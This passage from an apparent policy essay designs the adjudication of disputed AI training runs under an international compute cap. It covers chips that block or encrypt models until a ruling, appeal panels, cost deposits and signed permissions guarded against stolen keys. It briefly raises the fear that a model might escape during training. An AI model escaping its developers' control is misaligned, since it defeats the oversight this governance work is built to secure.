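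Molina-Jimenez and Felizia (2023), in *On the use of smart hybrid contracts to provide flexibility*, generally prefer code that monitors people to code that blocks them, because a person can examine the records afterwards. They accept blocking where prevention is strictly necessary, and propose contracts that pause for human judgement when a decision would have irreversible effects. A disputed run above a red line seems to meet both conditions.

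If the finished model could cause $100 billion of damage, a 30-day block is worth its $14.4 million cost as long as the chance of that damage is above about 1 in 7,000. For a model that can only design antibodies, the chance may be lower than that, and the calculation leaves out anyone who dies waiting for a vaccine. But $14.4 million probably overstates the cost of the idle chips, because the laboratory could save its partly trained model and use the chips for other permitted work.

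The chips might also be able to finish the run but keep the model locked inside. The guarantee processors could encrypt the model and withhold the key until the panel ruled. If the laboratory lost, the chips would delete the key. This would save the 2.3 days of computing time, but the laboratory would still have to wait for the ruling. The arrangement would be reasonable if the states feared only what people might do with the model, but not if they feared that the model might escape during training or that the laboratory's government might break into the chips to get it.

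If the laboratory wins, the states should compensate it for the idle chips. Otherwise a rival could use appeals to delay the laboratory's work at no cost to itself. Likewise, a state that asks the approvers to stop a run the chips have allowed should have to deposit the cost of the delay, $480,000 a day in this case, and lose the deposit if the complaint proves baseless.

### Who hears the laboratory's appeal

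The three complaints need different judges and different evidence.

| Complaint | Who decides | Main evidence | Deadline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chips measured wrongly | Three engineers from different blocs | Signed logs; recomputed samples of the work | Day 3 | Corrects this run's count |
| The cap does not cover this run | Five-member panel | Text and stated purpose of the rule; code, data and logs | Day 10, or day 30 after an appeal | Binds this case only |
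| The cap should change | The approvers | Tests of models trained near the cap | Next regular review | Changes the ruleset for everyone |

If the engineers find a fault that affects other chips, they should report it to whoever is responsible for patches. The panel's members could be drawn by lot from a list that all five approvers accepted in advance, excluding anyone from the laboratory's country or from a state that has complained about the run. Appeals would go to five other people from the same list.

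The laboratory should have to prove its case, as the buyer of the chickens did, because wrongly releasing a model is harder to correct than wrongly delaying one. For the same reason, four of the five panel members should have to agree before the run can continue. If the panel misses its deadline, the run should stay blocked, but the states should pay for the extra days and replace any member who causes the delay.

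The cap limits total computation because computation helps to determine what a model can do, so the panel should ask how much of the antibody model's ability comes from the earlier model. The laboratory could help to answer this by training two small antibody models, one from scratch and one that starts from a small protein model. If starting from the protein model makes a large difference, the operations should be counted together. The laboratory might also produce separate budgets, staff and research plans to show that it has two projects. These would be good evidence in a commercial dispute, but they have little to do with the purpose of the cap.

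On these facts the laboratory would probably lose, because its second run starts directly from the first model. It could still ask the approvers for a medical exemption, which would make an open exception to the cap without changing the meaning of "run". The panel might well decide differently if the chips had loaded the protein model only to compare results. The log would still include the earlier operations, but the laboratory might be able to show that they did not influence the new model.

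The panel would then sign a permission for that run, containing a fingerprint of its code and data, a ceiling of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an expiry date. Anyone who stole the panel's keys could use such permissions to loosen the cap. To limit the damage, the chips could reject any panel permission above twice the cap and wait two days before acting on any other. In that time, any two approvers could send the case to appeal.

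The panel should publish its reasons, and later panels should follow them or explain why not. But the ruling should not change the ruleset, because the cap could then be rewritten through three or four similar cases without the approvers' signatures. When the same question has come up three times, the approvers should have to vote on a clearer definition. Until they adopt one, every laboratory in the same position has to bring its own case and may lose ten days, which costs $4.8 million if 10,000 chips sit idle.
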